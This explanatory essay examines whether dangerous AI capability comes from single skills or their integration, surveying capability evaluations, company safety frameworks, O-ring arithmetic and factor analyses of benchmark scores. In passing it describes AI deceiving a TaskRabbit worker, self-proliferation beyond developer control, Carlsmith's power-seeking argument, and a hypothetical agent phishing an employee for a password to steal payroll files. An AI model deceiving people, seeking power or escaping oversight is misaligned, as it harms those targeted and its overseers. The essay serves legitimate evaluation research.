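# Whether combined skills, rather than single skills, make AI systems dangerous

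## Skills, integration and tests for dangerous abilities

AI companies and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new AI models for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these evaluations measure one ability at a time, but most serious harms require several abilities used together.

Suppose testers ask one model to pick out the machine with outdated software from the results of a network scan, write a short program to order, and write a message that readers find persuasive. These are three separate tasks, and it passes all of them. The testers ask a second model to fetch the payroll files from a simulated company's network. It scans the network, chooses a machine, and writes code to get in. When the code fails, it writes to an employee for a password instead, and carries on until it has the files.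 The results don't show whether the first model could have done the same, because nobody asked it to, but most people would call the second model more dangerous.

Operations run mostly by AI have already happened outside the laboratory. In 2025, attackers misused a model made by the AI company Anthropic for a largely automated set of cyber attacks, according to a company report cited in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 13 countries.

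A skill is an ability that can be tested by itself with a short, bounded task. Integration is choosing, ordering and joining several skills to reach one goal. It includes recovering when a step goes wrong, as the failed code did in the payroll example. Which tests are worth running depends on whether danger comes mainly from the skills, from their integration, or from something underneath or outside both.

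### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes in text and produces text. Singapore AISI defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. But *Defining AI Agents* states that the term has no widely accepted definition, and builds on work that treats agency as a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

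A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word for the tools a model receives, such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model only writes text, such as a request to run a certain command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the job is finished or the scaffold stops the attempt.

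*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds another layer, the deployed service, with its login credentials, permissions and the organisation responsible for it. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot directly change it, however well the agent could describe the change.

So a test of the bare model may be a poor guide to an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers reveal how the agent will act, and argues that the model and the agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. It deals with how agents behave rather than how able they are, but the same doubt applies to ability.

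### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Many benchmarks are part tests, which measure one skill in isolation. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute has two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with a doctorate in biology average 40 to 50% on the biology set. The institute first tested a model that beat them in 2024, and the best models have since scored far higher. These results are strong evidence about a model's knowledge, but much weaker evidence about whether it could guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, including failed cultures and missing equipment.

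A whole-task test gives the agent a realistic goal and leaves it to work out the many steps needed to reach it. These tests cost more to build and run, and a failure is harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked a skill, or it may have had every skill but lost track of the task. The testers may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. In the October 2024 entry of its public safety policy history, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts by the model, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities to be low. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance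 Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds and techniques may follow.

### How the tests came to follow skills and domains

Much of this work was shaped by a list of dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and several research centres. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divides testing into dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, and alignment evaluations, which assess whether it would be inclined to do it.

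For the capability half, they listed nine abilities in a table: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested), and self-proliferation (escaping its developer's control, earning money and running more AI systems). They left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet or understanding text, though they thought these might matter too.

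The nine entries on the founding list mix single skills and combinations of skills under one heading. Deception comes close to being a single skill. Cyber-offence includes finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network and evading detection, which together make up most of an operation. Long-horizon planning is almost integration by definition, because it requires the model to adapt its plans to unexpected obstacles.

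Shevlane and colleagues wrote that the riskiest scenarios would involve several dangerous capabilities together, and called for research into which combinations were worst. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued its own aims. They added that a user, hired workers or another AI system could sometimes supply a capability the model lacked.

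They also wanted testers to try models with and without external tools, and to try to uncover hidden abilities. For example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting significantly improved its performance.

The first tests for dangerous abilities differed in what they measured. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. As part of that work, it used GPT-4 to generate deceptive messages to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. OpenAI and its outside testers checked whether GPT-4 could help with cyber operations and buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a test that came close to isolating a single skill, a game called "Make-me-say" in which a model must steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

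Companies then wrote the scheme into policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that graded risk from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, lists twelve developers with published policies of this type in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

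The current lists overlap heavily. The table is based on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the OpenAI framework mentioned above, and a summary of two years of government testing by the AI Security Institute (2025).

| Institution | Areas of concern |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
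| OpenAI | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber security; biology and chemistry; autonomous behaviour; safeguards; human influence |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The list no longer includes persuasion, one of the four original categories.

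Most of these entries are domains, or kinds of harm, and a domain can contain both part tests and whole-task tests. A single threshold can also cover both. In OpenAI's scheme, a model reaches the middle tier for cyber offence if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, meaning the scarce or weak elements that limit the whole. It can do this either by automating operations end to end against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The first route is integration, while the second is much closer to a single decisive skill. Because either is enough, OpenAI does not have to say which matters more.

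Singapore AISI reports that some developers' evaluations no longer rule out "high" risk in cyber attack or in biological weapons. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level up, "critical", for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### Four answers to where the danger lies

One view is that a few decisive skills make AI systems dangerous, and that an attacker can easily find everything else. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is close to this view, because it applies to AI systems that can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. Google DeepMind likewise sets its thresholds by looking for the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm. If this view is right, success on whole tasks should jump when a model's score on one particular skill passes a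 certain level, and should change little with its scores on other skills. Models that score highly on every supposedly decisive skill but still fail the whole task would be evidence against this view.

The integration answer is that the danger comes from combining skills. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. A formal version of the argument relies on complementarity, which means that a gain in one skill is worth more when the other needed skills are strong. If this is right, there should be an integration gap, a difference between a model's success on the whole task and the success expected from its scores on the parts. For example, if a task has five steps, a model manages each 90% of the time when tested separately, and failures are independent, its expected success rate on the whole task is about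 59%. A model that succeeds 20% of the time is bad at combining its skills, and one that succeeds 80% of the time is probably noticing its mistakes and trying again. If part scores accurately predicted whole-task results across many models, integration would explain little beyond what the individual skills already explain.

A third possibility is that one general ability improves both the separate skills and the capacity to combine them. Shevlane and colleagues expected dangerous-capability results to often correlate with a model's overall capabilities, and Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other signs, to decide whether a new version of a model needs fresh testing. If this view is right, scores on unrelated tests should rise together, which factor analysis can examine, and a model's general scores should predict its performance on complete dangerous tasks about as well as any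 specialised test. A model with mediocre general scores that excelled at complete cyber operations would count against this view, as would two models with equal general scores that differed greatly in the tasks they could complete.

Another possibility is that access, tools and permissions matter more than anything inside the model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that identical models can carry different risks if one is isolated in a test environment and the other can use tools and contribute to consequential decisions. They also note that a narrow capability can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI fits this view, since it combines extensive access to sensitive assets with only "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge. If so, the same model will become far more dangerous with a better scaffold or wider permissions,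 while a stronger model with unchanged access will add little danger. This view would be less plausible if weak models kept failing even with every tool available while strong models succeeded with only a command line.

These answers can each be partly true, and much of the everyday evidence does not distinguish between them. When a new model completes an attack that its predecessor could not, it usually has better individual skills, better integration and higher general scores, and its testers may well have improved the scaffold too. Comparisons are more informative when they hold some of these factors constant, either by giving the same whole task to two models with equal scores on its parts or by testing one model in two scaffolds.

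## The argument that combining skills creates the danger

The case for blaming integration has four steps:

1. Serious harms require several skills.
2. A model can have every one of those skills and still fail to use them together.
3. The ability to join skills can arrive earlier or later than the skills themselves.
4. So part tests can misjudge how dangerous a model is.

The argument that combining skills creates the danger involves two separate ideas. The first is that skills may be worth more together because a task needs all of them, as a car needs both an engine and wheels. The second is that models may differ in how well they combine the skills they have. If only the first were true, an evaluator could test each skill separately and calculate how well a model would do the whole task. Testing whole tasks is worth the expense mainly if the second is also true.

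### Do serious harms require several skills?

The payroll theft in the earlier example required a network scan, a sensible choice of machine, some code and a persuasive message. Making a biological weapon also requires a great deal of physical work. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the safety report leaves it quite uncertain how much AI raises the real risk, because of the practical barriers to making such weapons.

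But some harms seem to take only one skill. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about narrow abilities that act through powerful interfaces. They add that a single action can do lasting damage even if the system then stops running and never has to outwit anyone. For example, if a program could only forecast river levels, but its forecasts controlled the gates of a dam, one bad forecast could flood a town.

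The flood did require many abilities, but engineers had supplied all but one of them when they built the gates and let the forecasts control the gates' operation. So the harm takes many abilities, as the first step of the argument claims, but the model doesn't always need to have them all. It needs only those its surroundings don't supply, so an evaluator who finds only one dangerous skill still has to ask what the model is connected to. The first step is more likely to hold for attacks on defended targets, where nobody has built the machinery for the attacker.

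The list of required skills is also easy to get wrong. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warns against assuming that "obviously task X requires capability Y", and thinks such claims about AI have a poor track record. People might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the strategy game StarCraft, but Carlsmith found it unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays it, plans in that way. The steps that human attackers go through are therefore only a reasonable first guess at what a model needs.

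### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's own argument is a careful example of danger that depends on several abilities at once. He is concerned with AI systems that gain and keep power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal. He focuses on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
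- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The world model it plans with is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

The worry mostly goes away if a system lacks any one of these skills. A system that is excellent at classifying proteins but makes no plans has no use for power. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, does plan, but it models only the game, so it can't work out that more computing power would help it win. A system that plans and understands power but is poor at the tasks that bring it would be fairly easy to stop.

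Carlsmith's definitions also require skills to work together. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it makes the plan in order to choose its own actions. A system that knows a great deal about the world still lacks strategic awareness, the third condition, if it doesn't use that knowledge when it plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A quiz could test whether a system has that knowledge, but not whether it plans with it.

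The three conditions are a limited guide to which systems are dangerous. Carlsmith says he leans towards conditions that are necessary for danger over ones that are sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. He also allows several systems to meet the conditions together when none does alone. The conditions also concern only one particular harm. A model misused by a criminal does not need its own objectives or understanding of power, because the criminal has both.

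### Is joining just another skill?

A sceptic may ask what more a model needs if it can already scan, choose, code and persuade. Perhaps it must also decide what to do next, keep track of what it has done, and notice when something has failed. But testers can write short tasks for those abilities too, for example by showing the model a half-finished operation and asking for the next move. In that case combining skills is simply one more skill, and the argument reduces to the view that a few decisive skills matter.

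This objection will turn out to be right if short tests of planning and error-spotting predict success on whole tasks. One reason to doubt that they do is that a short test usually reveals part of the answer. A tester who asks a model to find the mistake in a program has already told it that there is one. In the middle of an operation, the model gets no such hint and has to check for mistakes at the right moment while working on something else. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that strong results on a reasoning task don't establish reliable planning, tool use or execution.

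A team of people can also include everybody it needs and still do badly, for instance because its members are confused about the goal. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon notes on the psychology of teams, expresses this as a formula in which actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses. This is only an analogy for an AI model, but it shows that in at least one well-studied case, having the parts is different from using them.

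### Four ways success can depend on skills

Saying that a harm "requires" five skills does not specify how success depends on them. Each skill can be expressed as the chance that the model performs its step correctly in one attempt. The simplest ways to combine the five chances into one number are to average them, multiply them, take the lowest, or take the highest.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, illustrates three of these with a city wall. The city's safety may depend on the total work of all the builders (the sum), on the lowest point of an uneven wall (the minimum), or, if there are several walls, on only the highest one (the maximum). The product suits an operation in which every step must work and each can fail independently.

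The table shows what each rule gives for five skills, and how much whole-task success rises when one skill improves from 0.6 to 0.95.

| Rule | All five at 0.6 | All five at 0.95 | Gain from one better skill, others at 0.6 | Gain from one better skill, others at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (as an average) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 |
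| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0 |

The last two columns show whether the skills complement one another. Under the product, the same improvement adds about six times as much for a model that is already good at everything else. Under the minimum, it adds nothing until the other skills are strong. Under an average, the skills don't complement one another, and under the maximum they replace one another, so a second good one adds nothing.

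The choice of rule can change a verdict completely. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages that contains most of these rules. Each average raises the scores to a power p, takes the mean of the results, and then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the product rule returned to the original scale, and as p approaches negative infinity, it becomes the minimum. Fourati applied these averages to published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten areas of cognition. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean was 16%, and the harmonic mean (p = −1) was zero.

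One score of zero, for storing long-term memories, caused the drop. The geometric mean was 16% only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number; a true zero would have made it zero. These scores measure human-like generality and date from 2025, so they don't directly measure danger today. But an evaluator who averages the scores for parts of a dangerous task is also choosing a rule for combining them, and should have a reason for that choice.

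Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the opposite mistake, where an evaluator multiplies all the factors together. A single zero then makes the whole risk zero, which is right only if the harm can't happen without that factor.

Real operations mix the rules. In the payroll example, the model could get in through code or through an employee, and then it had to find the files and copy them. If each way in works 60% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a model that tries only one gets in 60% of the time, as the maximum rule predicts. A model that notices the failure and tries the other gets in 84% of the time, and the extra 24 points come entirely from integration. Even the maximum rule takes some judgement when the routes differ in quality. University of Oregon's *Task performance* notes that a group that needs only its best member's answer still has to recognise who that member is.

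### The O-ring theory

A well-known source of the product rule is an economics paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, but it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one kind, its rubber O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer used the accident to introduce a model of production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can ruin the product. The model was meant to help explain, among other things, why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries.

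In Kremer's model, expected output is the workers' skills multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, then scaled by the number of tasks, the capital, and what each worker would produce if nothing went wrong. A skill q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who is perfect 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always leaves it at 95% of its value. The difference matters to an attacker, who can retry a step that usually works but may find that five slightly flawed steps produce an attack that never works.

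The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that workers' mistakes are independent of one another and that hiring more workers can't make up for lower skill. For example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good chef.

Five skills at 0.6 each give a product of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, while five at 0.95 give about 0.77. The gain from improving one skill is the size of the improvement multiplied by the product of the other skills. Raising one skill from 0.6 to 0.95 therefore adds about 0.05 (0.35 × 0.6⁴) when the other four are at 0.6, and about 0.29 (0.35 × 0.95⁴) when they are at 0.95. In Kremer's terms, the cross derivative is positive, meaning that one worker's skill is worth more when the other workers are more skilled. So the firms that will pay the most for an excellent worker are those that already have excellent people in every other job.

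The same arithmetic makes it hard to distinguish the integration view from the view that a few skills are decisive. A model with four skills at 0.95 and one at 0.1 completes the whole task about 8% of the time, as does the model with five skills at 0.6. Raising the one weak skill to 0.95 would bring the uneven model to 77%, while the even model would need all five skills raised to 0.95 to reach the same rate. Anyone studying the uneven model would conclude that a single skill decides everything, which is true of that model only because its other skills are already close to their maximum.

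In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in ordinary work. They study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together to determine the quality of the output. They conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the exposure of its tasks, will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because displacement depends on where the bottlenecks are. They also point out that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend the time saved on the rest. A criminal could likewise put all his effort into the one step that the model does badly.

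Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work made up of steps that must all be done in a fixed order. A firm can let AI perform several neighbouring steps in a row, with a person checking only the final output. Each added step lowers the chance that the final output is right, but it also saves a check. Small improvements in the AI may therefore change little until it is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile, at which point the firm hands over several steps at once.

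That jump is in how much work the firm entrusts to the AI, which itself improves smoothly in the model. The same could happen with misuse. An attacker who now checks every step might one day hand over the whole operation after an AI update that looked minor on every test of a single skill. The study's evidence fits the theory, since AI does tend to perform steps next to other steps that it performs, but this evidence comes from lawful business processes and can't be used to predict a date or a threshold for attacks.

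A curve that bends upwards isn't proof that skills multiply, because late gains can be worth more for other reasons. *Workflows and Automation* observes that doing one task can make a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing them for the practice, but automating the rest has a larger effect.

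Not all work follows the product rule. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones supposes that besides O-ring jobs there are "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Some attacks look foolproof in this sense. For example, ten thousand clumsy fraudulent emails may earn as much as a few excellent ones. A low product is also less reassuring when a model can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 8% of the time has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, if the attempts are independent and the early failures don't alert anyone.

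### Complementarity and the integration gap

Complementarity comes from the task, so it doesn't require a model to be especially good at combining skills. An integration gap depends on the particular model, which may combine its skills badly or make up for its own mistakes.

Suppose two hypothetical models both score 0.95 on each of five tests, each covering one part of a task. The product rule predicts that each model will complete the whole task 77% of the time. When tested on the whole task, model A succeeds 40% of the time and model B 90%.

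Complementarity can't explain the difference, because the task and the part scores are the same for both models. Model A is bad at integration, achieving about half of what its part scores predict, but it still has strong complementarity. If that ratio held at other skill levels, improving one skill from 0.6 to 0.95 would add 0.02 when the others are weak and 0.15 when they are strong. Both gains are smaller than before, but the second is still about six times the first.

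Chance can't explain model A's result either, since five steps that each fail 5% of the time can spoil at most 25% of attempts. Something must get worse when the steps are combined. Perhaps the model loses track of what it has found, or perhaps the part tests were easier than the real steps, which would be a fault in the tests. Model B's result is harder to interpret. The model may be recovering from more than half of its failed steps, the share needed to get from 77% to 90% by recovery alone. But if its failures tend to occur in the same attempts, it could reach 90% without recovering from any of them. To find out, testers would have to check the records of its attempts for mistakes that it corrected.

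An integration gap can also appear without any complementarity. Suppose a model does five unrelated chores, each worth one point, and averages 95% when it gets them one at a time but 70% when it gets them all at once. It has an integration gap, even though no chore depends on another.

### Do joining and the separate skills arrive at different times?

This distinction matters most for the claim about timing. Suppose a task needs five skills, and the success rate for each rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and finally 0.95. Under the product rule, success on the whole task rises from 8% to 17%, 33%, 59% and 77%. In this example, the whole-task rate rises only because each skill improves, and the model gets no better at combining them. But someone who saw respectable scores on the separate skills for a year, and then a sudden rise in complete operations, might think the model had learned to combine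 its skills. A sceptic can fairly say that much of the apparent evidence for late integration is of this kind.

Better evidence would be a change in whole-task success while scores on the component skills stay the same. Chain-of-thought prompting provides some evidence of this kind, because it improved GPT-3's results without changing the model. That result shows that a model can have abilities nobody has yet got it to use, but not that the ability to run a whole operation develops separately from the component skills. The timing claim is therefore plausible but unproven as a general pattern.

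The ability to combine skills could also develop before one of the skills it needs. A model might be good at organising long projects and lack only some specialist knowledge of chemistry. One more round of training on chemistry would then immediately make a large difference to what the model could do, but a test of chemistry alone would show an ordinary improvement.

### Do part tests misjudge danger?

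A defender of testing each step separately can reply that such tests at least overstate the danger rather than understate it. If every step is necessary, a model can't complete the whole task more often than it completes its worst step. One very low score is therefore enough to judge the model safe on that task with little testing.

This is a good argument for using part tests to rule out danger, provided that the testers know which skills are necessary. In the payroll example, they might have thought that working code was essential, but when the model's code failed, it got the password from an employee. A low score is reassuring only if there is no way around the missing skill, and a model with good integration is good at finding one. Testing parts separately can also miss danger. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested software add-ons for AI agents that caused almost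 no harm one at a time but a great deal when an agent used them together.

High scores on individual skills can make a model look more capable than it is at the whole task. If the product rule holds, a model that scores 0.6 on each of five steps will complete the task about 8% of the time, so an evaluator who expects 60% overestimates it by a factor of nearly eight. Multiplying the scores would correct this, but only if they are chances of success at the actual steps, for the same model under similar conditions. Published results often don't meet that standard. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for dangerous-capability tests, describes the closest existing work as specific to one vendor, limited to a single capability, or made up of independent measurements that can't be combined into one profile.

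## Whether AI abilities share one general factor

An evaluator's job would be much easier if all of a model's abilities rose together. A high score on almost any hard test would then suggest that the model was also good at hacking, planning and laboratory work, and few models would have most of the skills needed for an attack but lack one. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether human abilities work this way. AI researchers have borrowed their methods and have some of the same disagreements.

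### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. A correlation expresses this tendency as a number, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in exact proportion, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman explained this pattern by a single underlying quantity, general intelligence, usually written g.

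The table shows invented correlations between the scores of many AI models on four tests. Two are sets of questions and two are agent tasks.

| | Mathematics | Science questions | Web browsing | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Science questions | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Web browsing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Software repair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis summarises such a table. It rescales the tests so that each has a variance (a measure of how much the models differ) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. It then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here every test gets a weight of 0.5. The variance of the weighted sum is a quarter of the total of all sixteen numbers in the table, or 12 ÷ 4 = 3. This weighted sum, called the first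 component, therefore accounts for 75% of the variance, so a single number for each model preserves most of the information in its four scores.

The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. In the example, it gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the two agent tasks and −0.5 to each of the two sets of questions, and it accounts for 15% of the variation. A model that scores high on it is better at agent tasks than its overall level would suggest.

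The first component's share of the variance can overstate how much the tests have in common. Even if four tests were unrelated, each component would account for 25% of the variance, and in a small sample chance correlations would push the largest one higher. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, which keeps only the components that are larger than those in random data of the same size. Many studies use a related method, factor analysis, which explains only the variance that the tests share and leaves out whatever is specific to each test, including measurement error. Some studies report a factor's share of the total variance and others its share of the shared variance, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

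### Studies of AI models

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores best: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next word (31%), and reasoning (17%). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which would be odd if one ability explained all the scores. But 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly by the usual standards. When Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples, most tasks fell into the same three groups.

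In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history and common sense were all positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

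Ilić and Gignac offer some methodological reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, and scores on long tests are less noisy. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. Noise affects the correlations a good deal. The lowest, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same source, one with 51 questions and the other with 41. That low correlation is better explained by noise than by the two sets requiring different abilities.

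More recent samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Each entry is a model at one reasoning setting. Every correlation between benchmarks was again positive, with an average of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance.

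Haznitrama and colleagues take their result as a criticism of standard benchmarks, which they think mostly measure the same thing. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental functions and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But one test, a visual puzzle in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, had almost no correlation with the benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the puzzle result suggests that a different choice of tests could produce a weaker general factor.

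A narrow set of tests can also produce its own "general" factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a single creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six kinds of creative work, and that remains after controlling for abstract reasoning. A strong first factor means that the chosen tests rank the chosen models in much the same order, which doesn't establish how many abilities there are.

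In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. He grouped models by period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last period began with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If the trend is real, general scores are becoming a worse guide to particular abilities.

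The evidence for it is weak. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four unrelated tests, given to only four models, would by chance produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. When he added new models in order of release and kept all the earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90%, although the old, weak models inflate that figure. The 79% in Zhu's much larger sample, nearly two years after reasoning models appeared, doesn't suggest a collapse either.

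Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and he sees specialisation there too. Most of this pattern results from the arithmetic of removing the component. When five tests have equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to zero, so the remainders must correlate negatively, at about −0.25 on average, and his average was −0.24. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises.

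### Epoch's index and the "Claudiness" component

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, is the analysis most directly relevant to agents. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, filling gaps with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it. The second was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

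The second component had its largest positive weights on four agent benchmarks, in which models do office work, operate a computer or build factories in a video game. It had negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

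The component measures only whether a model is relatively stronger at agent tasks or at vision and mathematics, given its general level. A high value therefore doesn't mean that a model is a good agent in absolute terms. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest and GPT-5 scored lowest, although GPT-5 is the more capable model overall.

In a separate comparison of benchmarks that had at least five models in common, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different subjects as between benchmarks from the same subject. This is the main justification for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

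Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks, so a simple average would favour those that took easy ones. Their method instead estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, from all the scores at once:

score = σ(α(C − D))

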